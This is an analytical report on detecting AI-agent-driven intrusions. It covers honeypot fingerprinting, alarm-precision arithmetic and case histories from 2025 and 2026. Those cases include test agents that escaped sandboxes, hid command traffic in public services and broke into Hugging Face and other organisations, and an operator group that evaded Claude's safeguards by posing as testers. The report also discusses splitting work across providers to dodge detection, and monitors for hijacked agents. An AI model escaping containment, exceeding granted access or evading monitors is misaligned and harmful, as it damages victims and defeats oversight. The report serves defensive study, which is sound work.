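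### False alarms that nobody counted

These accuracy figures measure success at identifying the right model among 15 or the right harness among four. A network detector has to tell agents from other visitors, such as scripts and people, but every run in the study came from an AI agent. The study therefore has no false positive rate for that task, and readers cannot calculate the precision of an alarm from it.

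The writing classifier would add to the false alarms if used as a detector, because it always returns the most similar known model, even for text a person wrote. A detector would need a rule for rejecting texts that don't resemble any of the models closely enough, and the researchers would have to test that rule on visitors who are not agents.

False alarms from scripts might be rare, because a script for guessing passwords is unlikely to write a plausible note on how to undo a software update. Pasquini and colleagues have put some of the decoys on the internet, where the decoys recorded real attacks, including one by a DeepSeek model in a harness that the study had not covered. They describe such findings as sparse and don't say how many visitors were scripts or people, or how often a decoy mistook one for an AI agent.

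The same gap affects other fingerprinting work. Pasquini and colleagues summarise Trace, a 2026 method that identifies the model family behind an attack from the commands it types on a honeypot. Trace was right in 98% of sessions, but it chose among only seven families in one scenario, and its test sessions resembled its training sessions. Another group used the actions and timings that a website recorded to identify which of 14 models was controlling a web browser. Two other groups distinguished web-agent frameworks by their network traffic and browser characteristics.

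Even a perfect fingerprint would identify the software but not its purpose. This hardly matters on a honeypot, because nobody has a good reason to connect to one. But on a company's network, a detector that recognised the software would also flag the legitimate agents that employees use.

An ordinary network sensor would also record much less than these decoys do. Pasquini and colleagues use data logged by the decoy's own software, such as names, texts and credentials. They leave raw packet analysis to later work because it would require attackers on more varied machines and in more places. A defender could see from flow records that a client closed a connection after exactly 30 seconds or opened four at once, but many ordinary programs do that too.

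For now, attackers' tools may be easier to notice than this suggests. In Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's threat analysts say that current frameworks for AI-driven attacks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in traffic and code that help defenders catch them. The analysts expect the attacks to become stealthier as the tools and models improve.

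## How were the AI-driven intrusions of 2025 and 2026 noticed?

Decoys record only the agents that visit them. AI agents have also broken into real organisations, and the published accounts of those intrusions describe who noticed them and whether the records used came from the AI developer, the victim or a network sensor in between.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed that somebody was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

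Anthropic relied on its records of how customers use Claude. Individual requests were hard to recognise as malicious because the operators claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms, and their software divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked legitimate in isolation. The sustained activity, which peaked at several operations a second, eventually triggered detection because many weak signals added up, as they did in the port-scan test.

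Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations. It gives no date for the group's first attack, so the delay before detection is unknown, but it concedes that the deception worked for long enough to launch the campaign. It doesn't mention any victim or network operator reporting the attacks first. Some may have noticed without telling Anthropic, which sees only the use of its own models.

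### The victim noticed first

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The test measured how well two of OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online and looked for material that would help them solve the test.

Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own records before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection to earlier that week. The company uses a language model to sort the records that its security software collects, and a combination of several signals revealed the attack. This is a success for the kind of alert sorting discussed earlier, but Hugging Face doesn't say how many harmless cases the system flagged, so nobody outside the company can calculate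 its precision.

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' first recorded action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and their last was about four and a half days later, at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut their network access. But the agents spent most of the first two days escaping from OpenAI's test environment, setting up a command channel and doing reconnaissance. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first file read from Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July, so Hugging Face stopped the agents less than three days after that.

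Hugging Face could have detected the intrusion sooner. Several layers of its security software produced signals during the attack, according to noze, but the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been and nobody connected them at the time. SANS, a security training organisation, describes the reconnaissance as a series of low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. The busiest day of the attack, with 7,677 of about 17,600 actions, was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

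A sensor outside the company would have had much less evidence of the intrusion. The agents passed commands and results through public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself, instead of setting up their own server. An alarm based on a site's reputation would not flag these services. Even in the logs, a simple search recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets until the investigators reproduced the agents' encoding.

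### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff and tools had noticed parts of the agents' behaviour well before Hugging Face did:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no immediate response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep inside the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
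| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal software store | Responders found that agents had taken control of the store, took it offline and blocked the flaw; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The first three warnings were about earlier activity by agents in the same environment, not the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

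The alert of 27 June is the most relevant to network detection because it flagged a port sweep, a pattern detectors have looked for over several decades. The detector worked, and the responders even found out that agents were using the software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. A more precise detector would not have helped, because the staff in effect treated a serious warning as a benign trigger. The activity came from an authorised hacking test, in which a port sweep is unsurprising.

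Agents triggered the alert of 19 July by breaking into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, in activity that did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found OpenAI's hostname in its own investigation. The two companies therefore made the connection by comparing records, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

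Press reporting differs slightly on the dates, but on either account the victim noticed first. *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?*, a summary of a Reuters investigation in The News, says OpenAI's staff confirmed the link over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Four people familiar with the testing told Reuters that the tests sometimes produce more data than the company's monitoring can handle. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies".

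### Breaches that went unnoticed for months

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models had been told to find a hidden piece of text on a simulated network without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

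The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so it went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything.

One outside system did react when a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 machines had already run it. One was a security company's scanner, from which the model obtained credentials that it used to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's systems inspect software, not network traffic. They detected a malicious package but did not identify an AI agent as its source. Anthropic learned of the incident from its own records.

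Another model scanned about 9,000 targets while looking for alternatives to one it could not reach. It probably chose machines that existed, in which case a telescope would have received no probes. Even if the targets had been random IPv4 addresses, a telescope covering 1/256 of the address space would have received only about 35. The scan was also small compared with the background traffic at the Berkeley laboratory, where many machines had each scanned more addresses in a day.

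Six runs in 141,006 is a base rate of about 1 in 23,500, roughly twice the rate Axelsson assumed. Anthropic could work with such a low rate because it had transcripts, which include the model's written reasoning. In all four runs of the most serious incident, the model eventually wrote that the system it was attacking was real. Anthropic also had a limited number of runs to search, so if a reviewing program wrongly flagged 1 harmless run in 1,000, people would have to read only about 141 extra transcripts.

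SecurityWeek reports that this review missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while compiling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another party's system. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 transcripts would have left about 481,000 to read, so the company must have used a much stricter filter or had software do most of the reading.

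### The cases side by side

Two other cases became public in September 2026. On 10 September, OpenAI reported to the Australian government that a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed on 18 June. OpenAI had learned of the access in August. Also in September, Google confirmed that intrusions had occurred during a test in May. These dates set an upper limit on the delays before discovery, but they don't show which records led to the discoveries.

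| Case | Start | Who noticed | Records used | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Not given | Anthropic, mid-September 2025 | Customers' use of Claude | Unknown |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, after finding the transcripts in August | Test transcripts | At least 6 months |
| Three Claude models | April 2026 for the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July | Test transcripts | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
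| Google's test | May 2026 | Unclear; Google confirmed it in September | Unclear | 3 to 5 months until confirmation |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI learned of it in August | Unclear | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Hugging Face | 9 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Its own security records | Under 3 days from first access to production |

No published detection history credits a network sensor outside the organisations involved, though network monitoring inside OpenAI did produce the 27 June alert.

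Security companies have also noticed some of these intrusions. *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, a Zero Hunt blog post, reports that Sysdig observed an intrusion on 10 May 2026 in which an AI agent carried out every step after the initial break-in. The intruder used 11 internet addresses and went from a publicly accessible notebook server to copying a database in under an hour. An alarm based on the activity of a single address would have had only part of the evidence, and a two-day delay in raising it would have been far too long.

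### Do these cases count against outside detection?

The six incidents with a published detection history are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Outside sensors noticed none of them first, but if the incidents were independent, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with such sensors being first to notice up to 39% of intrusions.

The six incidents were not discovered independently. Hugging Face's disclosure came before OpenAI made the connection, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and preparing that review for METR uncovered the fourth Anthropic incident. If only GTG-1002 and Hugging Face count as independent discoveries, the limit rises to 78%. OpenAI's alert of 19 July might have led to the same result without Hugging Face's announcement, but that would add only one more independent discovery.

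Public cases over-represent intrusions detected by AI developers. An intrusion gets onto a list like this only if somebody establishes that an AI agent was responsible, which a developer can do immediately from its own records. A network sensor that caught the same intrusion would record a scan or an odd transfer, and the victim might well attribute it to a person or a script. Hugging Face concluded from a log of more than 17,000 events that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it could not tell which model the agent used.

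Five of the six incidents also happened during tests. The agents ran on systems that the developers or their partners controlled, and the developers had switched off safeguards that protect released products. OpenAI argues that those safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe, and Anthropic argues that they would have blocked what its models did. The sixth incident, GTG-1002, involved a product in normal use, and its operators got past the safeguards for a while by pretending to be security testers.

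There were probably also far more intrusions than the known cases. The organisations that Anthropic contacted would presumably still be unaware if it had not told them, and a criminal using an agent has no reason to notify the victims. Developers also know of more misuse than these few cases. Malpedia's entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as a related publication, with labels for 37 groups, though not all of them necessarily broke into anything.

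A better reason to doubt outside sensors is that the agents' traffic would have looked much like legitimate traffic. GTG-1002 used mostly open-source security testing tools, so its scans would have resembled those of a hired tester. The agents at Hugging Face communicated through reputable public sites. In both cases, the records that revealed the activity included details that flow records omit, such as the requests to the model or the commands run on the victim's machines.

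### When operators use several providers

Developers' logs may also become less useful. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 because enough of its sustained activity went through Claude. An operator who divided the same work among several companies' models would leave each company with only part of the evidence.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how much splitting tasks among providers could matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that one account in a million belongs to an intruder, and that each of a series of suspicious tasks is twice as likely to come from an intruder as from a legitimate customer. If the tasks are independent evidence, 20 of them multiply the odds by 2^20, or about a million, which makes the odds roughly even. If the operator splits the tasks evenly among five providers, each sees only four, which multiply the odds by 16, to about 1 in 62,500. A provider that acted on that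 evidence alone would disturb tens of thousands of innocent customers for each intruder.

The providers could recover the lost evidence by pooling their records, but they would first have to work out that five accounts with different names and payment details belonged to one operator. They would also have to share information about many legitimate customers.

GTG-1002's software already had most of what such a division requires. It tracked each attack outside the model and combined the results of separate sessions, and its tools used MCP, which also works with other companies' models. Anthropic gives no indication that the group used other companies' models, though it could not have seen such use.

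The Hugging Face intrusion shows that agents in separate sessions can share work. Agents in separate tests exchanged credentials and techniques through the message board. One test run read data that another had stolen but never touched Hugging Face's production systems itself, so anyone reading only its transcript would have missed the break-in. All of these agents belonged to one company, which could eventually reconstruct what happened from its own logs, and this would have been much harder if the logs had been split among several companies.

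An attacker can also avoid providers by running a model on their own machines, and then no provider has any logs. Hugging Face's investigators did this when commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands, switching to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. Some attackers instead use models on servers that their owners have left open, as the decoys showed.

Dividing the work has drawbacks for the operator, who has to maintain more accounts, any of which a provider may ban. Less capable models may also fail at the harder steps. If only one or two companies' models can find and exploit a new flaw, those companies will still receive the most revealing requests. The public cases don't show how many operators already work this way, so the argument is only a reasonable prediction so far.

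All the actions against a target reach that target's systems, however many models the operator uses. Hugging Face could reconstruct the intrusion from its own logs without knowing whose model was responsible. As providers see less, noticing intrusions will depend more on victims' logs and on whether victims examine them. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed intrusions that relied on weak passwords and other basic techniques.

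## What precision could a warning system for novel AI-driven activity reach?

The published accounts of intrusions don't show what precision a warning system could reach, because none gives the number of false alarms that the same monitoring produced. Estimating precision requires a base rate, a detection rate and a false positive rate. Only the base rate has been measured, and only weakly, so anyone making an estimate has to assume the other two.

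### An estimate from the decoy data

The honeypot that Reworr and Volkov built recorded three confirmed AI agents in 16,629,593 attempts, or about 1.8 in 10 million. Suppose that this is the base rate on the networks we want to protect. Suppose also that a detector meets the requirement Axelsson set for intrusions, with a detection rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. In 16.6 million events, the result would be:

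real alarms = 3 × 0.7 = 2.1

false alarms = 16.6 million / 100,000 = 166

precision = 2.1 / (2.1 + 166) = 1.2%

About one alarm in 80 would be real. For 50% precision, the false positive rate could be at most the detection rate times the base rate, or about 1.3 in 10 million. That is nearly 80 times lower than Axelsson's requirement, which few of the detectors he reviewed came close to meeting.

Three cases are also very few. A count of three would be unsurprising if the long-run average were anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8 confirmed agents in 16.6 million attempts, which would put precision between 0.3% and 3.6%. The table shows the effect of larger changes in the base rate, still with a detection rate of 70%:

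| Base rate | Precision at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 | Largest false positive rate for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 in 1 billion | 0.01% | 1 in 790 million |
| 1.8 in 10 million (3 confirmed agents) | 1.2% | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 8.4 in 10 million (14 possible agents) | 5.6% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 1.8 in 1 million | 11% | 1 in 790,000 |
| 1.8 in 100,000 | 56% | 1 in 79,000 |

Any of these rows could plausibly describe a real network. The first row might apply to a company whose traffic is mostly legitimate. Almost every connection to a decoy is hostile. If only 1 in 100 connections to the company were hostile, and agents made up the same share of hostile connections as on the decoy, the company's base rate would be 100 times lower than the decoy's.

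Other differences would raise the rate. The honeypot's count is a minimum and ends in December 2025, before Symantec's dozens of cases. A successful intrusion also contains many events. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions, so a network with a billion events a year and one such intrusion would have a base rate of about 1.8 in 100,000, as in the last row. Half of the alarms would then be real, but all of those would be about the same intrusion.

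Other counts are not much better. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that policymakers have "almost no empirical basis" for assessing how autonomous attacks are changing the threat, and cite this as one of their main reasons for investing in detection.

### Adding a second stage

Instead of one very strict detector, an operator could use two ordinary ones in sequence. Suppose that the first has a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and the second a rate of 1 in 1,000, and that each has a detection rate of 70%. If they miss agents independently, together they catch 49%. At the decoy's base rate, precision depends on how many of the first detector's false alarms the second one repeats:

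| False alarms that the second stage passes on | Combined false positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent errors) | 1 in 10 million | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

If their errors are independent, two detectors that are nearly useless separately can together come close to 50% precision. In the last row, the pair does worse than the single detector in the first estimate, which had the same false positive rate but caught 70% of agents.

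Legitimate agents could easily cause such an overlap. For example, the first stage might flag sessions that move faster than a person could, and the second might use a language model to judge whether the commands look like an AI agent's work. Both would correctly flag a company's own maintenance agent as an agent. A second stage that checked whether anybody had authorised the session would be more useful, if the company keeps records of authorisation.

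### Counting by network and day

A national warning centre could assess once a day whether each participating network is under an AI-driven attack, rather than judge single events. Suppose that 1,000 networks take part and that 10 attacks occur each year, each affecting one network on one day. The figure of 10 is an assumption, since nobody knows the true number. With 365,000 network-days in a year, the base rate would be about 1 in 36,500.

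If the system caught 80% of the episodes, it would raise 8 real alarms a year. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would also raise about 3,650 false ones, so its precision would be 0.2%. The average network would receive a false alarm about every hundred days and a real one every 125 years. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, there would be about 37 false alarms a year, and precision would be 18%. For half of the alarms to be real, the system could raise only 8 false alarms a year, or about one every 46,000 network-days.

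As with host-days, a false positive rate of 0.01% per network-day is harder to achieve than it looks, because it requires a much lower rate per event. If a network produces a million events a day and the system raises an alarm whenever it flags any of them, the false positive rate for each event would have to be about 1 in 10 billion.

Comparing alarms across networks could help much more than a stricter threshold. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to attack many organisations at once, so the centre could act only when three or more networks raise an alarm on the same day. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the 1,000 networks raise one false alarm every ten days on average. If the false alarms are independent, three or more would occur on the same day about once in 18 years. A campaign that hit 20 networks in one day would trigger the rule about 96% of the time, even if the detector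 caught only 30% of the individual attacks.

This works only for large, simultaneous campaigns, so an attacker could avoid the rule by spreading the 20 attacks over 20 days. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because an update that makes a popular program start using an AI agent could cause alarms on hundreds of networks on the same morning.

### What novelty adds

The detection rates of 70% and 80% are guesses. Testers normally estimate a detection rate from known examples, but very few AI-driven attacks are known, and a new kind of attack has no known examples. Even if a detector caught all three of the honeypot's confirmed agents, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be 63%.

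Zaro's tests on unseen families of attacks give some idea of the uncertainty. The four detectors, trained on other attacks, caught between 23% and 76% of the unseen ones on average. At the decoy's base rate and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision would be 0.4% at the lower detection rate and 1.4% at the higher. Both are very low, but the share of new attacks missed would range from about a quarter to about three quarters.

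This also makes the absence of alarms hard to interpret. Suppose the 1,000 networks raise no alarm in a year. If the system detects 80% of episodes, the rate was probably below about 4 episodes a year. If it detects only 20%, the rate could have been as high as 15.

The false positive rate is easier to measure, because harmless events are plentiful. But a tester who sees no false alarms has not shown that the rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarm in n independent harmless events is (1 − f)^n. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

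(1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 24 million harmless events without a false alarm to certify a false positive rate of 1.3 in 10 million, the rate needed for 50% precision. One false alarm would raise the requirement to about 38 million. The honeypot's entire record of 16.6 million attempts is too short. Even if a detector had raised no false alarms on it, the detector's precision could still be as low as 41%.

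A busy network can produce 24 million events in a few weeks, but at the decoy's base rate these would include about four real agents, so testers would have to investigate every alarm to find out whether it was false. Events from one network are also not independent. If 19 related flows provide only as much evidence as one independent case, as Alemayehu and colleagues' estimate implies, testers would need about 450 million events, and a month on one network would still show little about the harmless activity on others.

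### Detectors that look for hijacked agents

AI security researchers have recently started to measure precision at low attack rates for a related problem, the hijacking of legitimate AI agents. An attacker can plant instructions in an e-mail or web page that an agent will read, and the agent may then carry them out. A company can look for hijackings in the agent's trace, the record of which tools it used and what they returned.

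Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found eleven earlier evaluations of detectors that read such traces. Where the test data included normal sessions as well as attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of sessions. No evaluation varied this share, so Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions, fixed the thresholds on the training data and calculated precision at lower attack rates.

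One detector, based on which tools the agent had used and on measurements such as session length, had an AUROC of 0.879. If 20 in every 1,000 sessions were attacks, it would catch about 15 of them and flag 188 harmless sessions, for a precision of 7.6%. If 1 in 1,000 were attacks, precision would be 0.4%. A neural network that used the sequence of tools as input had an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 24% at the 2% attack rate, but it caught only 68% of attacks.

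The mix of harmless sessions mattered about as much as the attack rate. AgentDrift contains ordinary harmless sessions and a smaller group designed to resemble attacks. The first detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the difficult ones. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. A tester can therefore triple the detector's precision by choosing easier harmless sessions.

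A third detector, which read the full text of each session, raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. By the rule of three, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. That would be low enough at a 2% attack rate, where precision would be at least 77%. At the decoy's base rate, precision could be anywhere from 1 in 26,000 to 100%.

The perfect score also came from a shortcut. AgentDrift's text came from templates that differed between attacks and harmless sessions, so the word "2026" alone was strong evidence that a session was harmless. When Abbasi and colleagues tried the detector on recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.520, close to chance, and it flagged nothing. The other detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better there.

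AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor released by Meta, did transfer to the two benchmarks, neither of which was used to train it. It judges whether each action serves the user's request. With Llama 3.3 it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo but flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions, so its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 it flagged only 3.8% of harmless sessions, for a precision of 32%. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a precision of 5.4%.

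These tests are small, and the AgentDojo sample has only 392 harmless sessions. A hijacked agent is also a different target from an intruder's own agent. But a warning system for whole networks would have a harder task, because network sensors lack the complete records of agents' actions that these detectors had, and a 2% attack rate is more than 100,000 times the decoy's base rate.

### Do error rates carry over to a new setting?

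All of these estimates apply the precision formula to error rates measured elsewhere. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) checked this approach with financial data. Its detector treated sudden price movements as a sign that an official economic announcement had just come out, and public calendars showed which announcements were real.

The same detector's precision varied widely across three sets of dates. On the US Federal Reserve's meeting dates, all of which had an announcement, every detection was real. On the first Fridays of each month, 9% of detections were false. On a third set, where only about one date in ten had an announcement, 81.7% were false. Averaging the precision on the first two sets would have predicted 95.5% for the third, but the actual precision was 18.3%. The precision formula predicted 17.7%.

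The formula did well because one false positive rate, about 36%, fitted all three sets of dates. Huang and colleagues conclude that error rates transfer between settings and precision does not. They are right about precision, but error rates transfer only if harmless events are similar in both settings. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, to simulate agents using software that was new to the detector, the first detector's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. On a network where people keep adopting new AI tools, the formula would still be correct, but the error rate entered into it could soon be out of date.

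### BioWatch: twelve years without a real alarm

Governments already run warning systems for events that almost never happen. BioWatch, which the US Department of Homeland Security started in 2003, collects air samples in more than 30 cities to detect the release of a biological weapon. Laboratories test the samples for the genetic material of dangerous microbes, and a result can take up to 36 hours.

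According to GAO's *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, BioWatch raised 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, none of them caused by an attack. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, put the number of samples analysed in the millions. If that means at least two million, then at most about 1 sample in 13,000 caused an alarm, a low rate for a laboratory test.

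Precision was still zero, as it would be for any system that raised an alarm in a period without attacks. The false alarm rate is more informative. If 30 cities took part throughout, there was one false alarm in about 900 city-days, or 0.11%. The same daily rate across 1,000 computer networks would produce about 400 false alarms a year. If the system also raised 8 true alarms that year, precision would be about 2%.

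Most of the false alarms occurred because the test for *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes rabbit fever, also reacted to a harmless relative that lives in the environment. Experts told GAO that before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common such relatives were. The equivalent for networks would be legitimate AI agents, which few organisations have counted.

BioWatch also shows that a second test can fail to remove false alarms when it shares a cause of error with the first. The programme declared an alarm only if a second test confirmed the first, but for years laboratories used the same family of tests, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for both. In 2011 and 2012 the programme adopted a stricter threshold, a first test that looked for different genetic signatures, and a new confirming test that could distinguish the harmless relatives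 from the targeted pathogens. Alarms fell from 23 in 2010 to 5 in 2012 and to none in the next two years. GAO considers this consistent with the changes having worked, but its auditors did not test that explanation, and the yearly number had previously varied between 4 and 31.

The stricter threshold could also have made the system less likely to detect an attack, and nobody knows how likely it was to detect one before the change. Officials said that BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. GAO found no reliable evidence for this, partly because testers can't release live pathogens in a city and have to use laboratory chambers and harmless substitutes. An AI warning system is easier to test because testers can run a real hacking agent on a network whose owner agrees, but the results apply only to similar agents.

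Low precision affected how people responded. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) describes alerts that health authorities disregarded, sometimes after hours of deliberation. Homeland Security officials had argued that these weren't false positives, because the system had detected something in the air, even if it was harmless. Security analysts would call such alerts benign triggers. The distinction didn't help the authorities, who needed to know whether there had been an attack.

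### How the test-ban network deals with false events

The network that monitors the nuclear test ban has a much better record. Its stations detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air. Software at the International Data Centre in Vienna combines signals from several stations into successive lists of events, with their times and places. The conference summary *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023) describes these lists as the centre's first products that would show a suspicious explosion. The first list appears about an hour and a half after the signals, and the third after about six hours.

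Analysts then review the third list. Graham and Le Bras report in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* that, even after two decades of operation, analysts reject about 43% of the list's events when they build a broad bulletin and about 50% for a stricter one. Events that the software missed and analysts added make up 17% to 20% of the final bulletins.

This 50% isn't the precision for nuclear tests. The stricter bulletin contains 666,465 events from 2000 to 2020, nearly all of them natural, and six are nuclear tests, all by North Korea. Given the shares of events that analysts rejected and added, the automatic list must have contained about 1.1 million events, so about 1 in 180,000 was a nuclear test. Confirmed AI agents were about 30 times rarer among the attempts on the decoy, but the two rates are close enough for a useful comparison.

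The system can work at such a low base rate partly because its volume is small. Its automatic list has about 140 events a day, and trained analysts check all of them, while NCSA still had nearly 14,000 alerts a day after automatic blocking. Natural events also differ from explosions in measurable ways, such as depth. All six tests happened within a few kilometres of each other, and North Korea announced them, which removed most of the doubt about what they were. An attacker who uses an AI agent has no reason to announce it.

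The analysts also look for events the software missed, which few security teams can do. They search the recorded waveforms, and this adds about 17% to the stricter bulletin, according to Ali and Alamneh's *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*. Most of the added events are smaller than magnitude 4.0. The bulletin contained 815,005 events for 2000 to 2024. The smallest North Korean test had a magnitude of 4.1, just above the range where the software misses the most events.

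Looking for smaller explosions would make the task much harder. Graham and Le Bras find that the number of earthquakes N above magnitude m follows

log₁₀ N = A − 1.33 m

where A is a constant. Each step down of one magnitude multiplies the number of earthquakes by 10^1.33, or about 21. A system that searched for tests of magnitude 3 would have to sort through 21 times as many natural events as one that stopped at 4. A warning system for AI-driven attacks would probably face something similar, because a large campaign stands out more than a single careful agent. Nobody has measured how quickly harmless lookalikes multiply as the attacks get smaller.

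### How precise does an alarm need to be?

After a positive BioWatch laboratory result, officials had to assess the situation and hold a national conference call before they could decide to release medicines. The acceptable share of false alarms differs at each step, and the same applies to responses to an alarm about an AI agent.

By Ulvila and Gaffney's rule, an alarm is worth acting on if its precision exceeds 1 / (C + 1), where C is the cost of wrongly doing nothing divided by the cost of wrongly acting. If a missed attack costs 999 times as much as a wasted check, a precision of 0.1% is enough. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as staying silent about a real attack, the accuser needs 99%. The table uses the decoy's base rate and a detection rate of 70%, and the cost ratios are only illustrations:

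| Response | Assumed C | Precision needed | Largest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically search stored logs | 999 | 0.1% | 1 in 7,900 |
| Ask an analyst to investigate | 9 | 10% | 1 in 880,000 |
| Disconnect a network | 1 | 50% | 1 in 7.9 million |
| Accuse a state in public | 1/99 | 99% | 1 in 780 million |

Existing detectors can meet the requirement for the first response, at least in tests. No detector is likely to meet the last requirement alone, but it doesn't have to, because investigators can add evidence. In the first estimate, 1.2% of alarms were real. If investigators confirmed 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirmed 1 in 1,000 of the false ones, the odds that a confirmed alarm was real would be 900 times higher than before the investigation, and 92% of confirmed cases would be real.

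That still doesn't justify an accusation, because the evidence shows that an agent attacked but not who was behind it. If investigators name the right state nine times in ten, only 83% of their accusations are correct. Network traffic is little help in identifying the operator. Some decoys can identify the model, but people in many countries use the same models.

A warning system could therefore be useful even at low precision, if people treat its alarms as a reason to look at better records. The danger is that someone acts on the alarm alone. At 1.2% precision, a government that treated an alarm as proof of an attack would be wrong about 79 times in 80.

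### What would change the estimate?

The simplest change would be an increase in AI-driven attacks. The table repeats the calculation for 1,000 networks, with the same 80% detection rate:

| Real episodes a year | Precision at a false positive rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 2% | 18% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 69% | 96% |

A tenfold increase in attacks would improve precision about as much as a tenfold reduction in the false positive rate. If attacks became this common, the main difficulty would shift from precision to finding the few serious attacks among many ordinary ones, and the serious attacks would again have a low base rate. Legitimate agents would probably also become more common along with hostile ones, which would raise the false positive rate.

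Agent identifiers are meant to account for legitimate agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents interacting with critical infrastructure, such as power or water companies, carry a lasting credential that the company can verify cryptographically. The company would log each visit, creating records of agent activity where almost none exist. They want governments to agree on compatible standards before incompatible commercial ones become established, and to require or reward their use.

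Hostile agents would not volunteer to carry identifiers, so the main benefit for precision is that a detector could ignore the agents that do. In the earlier mailbox example, where 2% of employees had agents that read their mail at machine speed, only about one alarm in 4,000 came from an intruder. If 95% of those agents carried identifiers and the detector ignored them, the share would rise to one in 200. If all of them did, it would return to one in three.

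The last 5% therefore matter a lot, and so do identified agents that turn hostile. A hijacked agent keeps its valid identifier, so a detector that ignored identified agents would miss the attacks that Abbasi and colleagues studied. The identifier shows who is responsible for an agent, but someone would still have to check what the agent does.

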